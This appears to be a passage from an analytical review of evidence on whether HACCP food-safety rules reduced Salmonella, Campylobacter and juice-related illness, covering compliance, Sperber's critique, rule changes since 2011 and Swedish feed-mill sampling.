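At first the illness figures looked good. *Campylobacter* infections fell from 24.6 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 12.7 in 2005, according to Healthy People 2010, a federal programme of health targets. The 1996 rule set no standard for *Campylobacter*, so the *Salmonella* tests can't have directly caused this fall, although a plant that cleans up to reduce *Salmonella* may well remove some *Campylobacter* too.

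The improvement didn't last. *Researchers find little if any progress toward reducing foodborne illness* (Beach, 2026) describes a study by the FDA, CDC and USDA, which found that the United States had met none of its 2020 targets for foodborne illness. *Campylobacter* infections rose from 16.2 per 100,000 people in 2016–2018 to 20.6 in 2023. *Listeria* and toxin-producing *E. coli* infections also rose, and *Salmonella* infections showed no detectable change.

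Most of these numbers come from FoodNet, a CDC network that actively looks for laboratory-diagnosed infections in ten parts of the country. It began in 1996, so it has almost no record of the years before HACCP. Since then, many laboratories have switched from growing bacteria from a patient's sample to quicker tests that detect genetic material, which pick up more of the mild infections. *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* (Tierney, Pendley Louis and colleagues, 2026) found that total *Salmonella* incidence was stable from 2004 to 2024. Infections confirmed by growing the bacteria fell by 9 per cent between 2006–2014 and 2015–2023. The stable total may therefore hide some real progress, but not enough to reach the 2030 target of 11.5 per 100,000, as the 2024 figure was 15.2.

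Hospital records go back further. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, found 27,790 *Salmonella* cases among Americans aged 65 or over who were admitted between 1991 and 2004. They fitted a trend line whose slope could change at the start of 1997, and allowed for the yearly summer peak. If HACCP had helped, admissions should have fallen faster after that date. Nationally, they fell by about 5 per cent a year both before and after it, with no significant change in the trend (p = 0.92). On the Pacific coast a decline began after 1997, while in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee an existing decline stopped.

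Chui and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that admissions would have been higher without HACCP. They also placed the change in trend a year before large plants had to comply and three years before very small ones did, which would make any effect harder to detect. *Salmonella* also reaches people through eggs, vegetables and pets, as well as meat.

Still, *Salmonella* admissions among older people were already falling before HACCP, so simple before-and-after figures may overstate its effect. One published estimate is that HACCP cut American foodborne illness by 20 per cent in seven years. At the rate Chui and colleagues measured before 1997, those admissions would have dropped by about 28 per cent in seven years with no new rule.

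### Juice, where the evidence is best

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used a stronger design, difference-in-differences. This takes the change in illnesses linked to juice and subtracts the change over the same years in a comparison group that the rule didn't affect, so that general improvements in food safety or changes in reporting cancel out. Using CDC data from 1998 to 2008, they estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

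This is good evidence that the juice rule worked, but the rule contained more than HACCP. It also required processors to cut the most resistant pathogen 100,000-fold. In a statement carried by Just Food, an association of food processors said this would clearly take pasteurisation or something equivalent. The association had wanted pasteurisation for all juice, and thought that would do more good than requiring HACCP. Warning labels also make the effect of HACCP harder to isolate, because they may have put some people off untreated juice before any processor had a HACCP plan. Buzby and Crutchfield, economists at the Department of Agriculture, write that the FDA proposed the labels together with the HACCP rule in April 1998, after an *E. coli* outbreak from juice.

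Seafood has been under HACCP rules since the 1990s, but the evidence on whether they have made it safer is only descriptive. Food Safety Magazine's *Regulatory Report* lists five confirmed multistate *Salmonella* outbreaks linked to fish and fish products, with 633 illnesses. Investigators often found poor cleaning and hoses that could spray contamination onto food. These are failures of the prerequisite programme, and a HACCP plan can set every critical limit correctly and still not prevent them.

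### Do businesses follow the procedure?

Safer food can be credited to HACCP only in plants that follow their plans. Pass rates for *Salmonella* standards are the closest national figures to a measure of compliance, but they show a plant's results, not how it achieved them. From 1998 to 2003, large broiler plants passed 92.1 per cent of their sample sets, small ones passed 84.7 per cent, and very small ones passed 6 of 12. In ground beef the order was reversed, with large plants passing 88.6 per cent and very small ones 97.3 per cent. Smaller plants therefore don't always do worse, at least where the process is simple.

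HACCP paperwork is a burden for small plants. Small and very small plants are the majority of those under federal inspection, according to FSIS (2026), and in June 2026 the government announced a plan to reduce their regulatory burden. Validation is one of the heavier duties because it requires both scientific support for the control and evidence from the plant's own premises, as FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) explains. A plant with five employees can take the scientific support from a published study but has to produce the in-plant evidence itself.

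Some monitoring fails because staff measure or record temperatures incorrectly. Food Safety Magazine describes staff who measure hot food at the bottom of the tray, next to the heat, when the danger is at the cooler surface. It also describes others who write down the required temperature whatever the thermometer reads, because they want to show that the process is under control.

Evidence on restaurants is even more limited. The inspection studies in the previous section recorded scores and violations but not whether the kitchen had a working HACCP plan.

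### Sperber's objection

William Sperber, who helped to develop HACCP at Pillsbury, argues in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table* (2005) that its success in food factories created a false expectation that it would work throughout the food supply. A cannery has a step that reliably destroys the hazard, but a farm, a lorry or a salad counter often has only measures that make contamination less likely. Sperber accepts the use of safety measures in those places but objects to calling them HACCP, because the name implies more control than they can deliver.

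*Fewer resources and funding cuts contributing to spike in foodborne illnesses* (Noguchi, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, iceberg lettuce caused a record outbreak of cyclosporiasis, a parasitic infection, and jalapeños caused *Salmonella* infections. People often eat both foods raw.

Sperber's standard may be too high. Codex Alimentarius doesn't require a critical control point to eliminate a hazard, and fast cooling counts as one even though it doesn't kill bacteria. This objection is fair for restaurants, which can measure both cooking and cooling. It is less convincing for a cutting board, where the control is a wash that may not work.

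HACCP's defenders also say that it has never had a fair test because most companies have applied it badly. The audit failures in the previous section support the claim about poor application. But if a procedure works only in companies with unusual skill and discipline, that is also a weakness of the procedure, and it matters to anyone considering it for a small kitchen.

The outcome evidence fits Sperber's argument fairly well. The clearest benefit is in juice, where processing includes a step that kills pathogens. Raw chicken has no such step before it leaves the plant, and its record is uneven. The two industries also differ in other ways, so this pattern does not prove the argument.

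New Food makes a related criticism, that HACCP treats each step of the food chain separately. If too many people still fall ill, the usual response is to tighten hygiene and HACCP at each step, but nobody is required to work out how much each step contributes to the illness.

### Changes to the rules since 2011

American regulators have since accepted strict controls outside critical control points (CCPs). Under the preventive controls rule that followed the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, a food company must still analyse its hazards, but it may control them through sanitation, allergen handling or supplier checks as well as at CCPs. The sanitation controls expressly cover contamination that passes from raw to processed food. This answers part of Sperber's objection, because a company can treat cleaning as essential without claiming it works like pasteurisation. The rule doesn't apply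 to restaurants or home kitchens, and the national illness figures since it took full effect are too crude to show whether it helped. GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, found that six federal measures of progress on outbreaks still had no baseline about five years into a ten-year programme.

The government first moved towards stricter limits on raw poultry. In 2024 FSIS set a limit of one *Salmonella* cell per gram for the chicken in breaded stuffed products, which people often undercook because they look ready to eat. It then delayed checking for compliance. Daily Intake (2026) reports that the agency now considers the test methods unsatisfactory because they give too many false positives at low levels, and that Consumer Reports has asked to see the evidence. Michael Hansen criticised the retreat in comments reported by Food Safety Magazine, arguing that even very low doses can cause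 illness.

On 26 June 2026 FSIS announced a voluntary pilot that again focuses on the production process. A plant can join by adding a validated CCP for *Salmonella* to its HACCP plan or by biomapping, which NCC Washington Report's *FSIS launches Salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (2026) describes as sampling at many points along the line to find where *Salmonella* levels change. In return, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (2026), FSIS will judge the plant on a period that starts at 13 weeks instead of the usual 52, so a plant that improves can show it sooner. A plant that maps its line could discover that contamination rises after a wash meant to reduce it, which testing the finished chicken would not reveal.

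### Hazards in the order of steps

These studies measure what happened after whole industries adopted a package of rules, and none isolates the part of HACCP that matters most for sequence-dependent harm. None compares the hazards that a HACCP team found with those that another team missed, or separately counts the hazards caused by the order of steps.

A study of Swedish animal feed comes closest to answering whether HACCP has made food safer. Wierup (2023), in *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*, begins with an outbreak between December 1981 and June 1982, when 80 of the 197 broiler flocks that one mill supplied with feed became infected with *Salmonella*. Tests of the finished feed were repeatedly negative, but staff eventually found the bacterium inside the production line.

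Mills began sampling along the line in 1988, and the practice became general in 1991. For broiler feed, they now sample every week at five points, from the pit where ingredients arrive to the bin for finished feed. Three of the points come after heat treatment, where new contamination would undo its effect. Over 15 years, the share of positive samples fell from about 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The number of infected flocks fell from about 40 a year to fewer than five.

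Wierup credits HACCP for most of this, and the timing gives some support. In 1984 the state stopped paying farmers for infected flocks they had to destroy, which gave them a strong reason to demand clean feed, but infections didn't begin to fall until 1988. However, mills had also started testing some finished feed in 1987, and nobody had sampled the production lines systematically before HACCP. HACCP also didn't always work. In 2004 and 2005, feed from two mills infected 78 pig herds after their owner switched to riskier soymeal, although both mills were sampling under HACCP.

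The study is good evidence that checking along a process can find contamination that checking the end product misses. It is weaker evidence about hazard analysis, because the law prescribes the same five points for every mill, so no mill's team had to find them. The samples also show where *Salmonella* is but not the order of events that led to it. A positive sample from a cooler can't show whether a worker carried the bacteria there from the intake pit or the bacteria survived the last cleaning.
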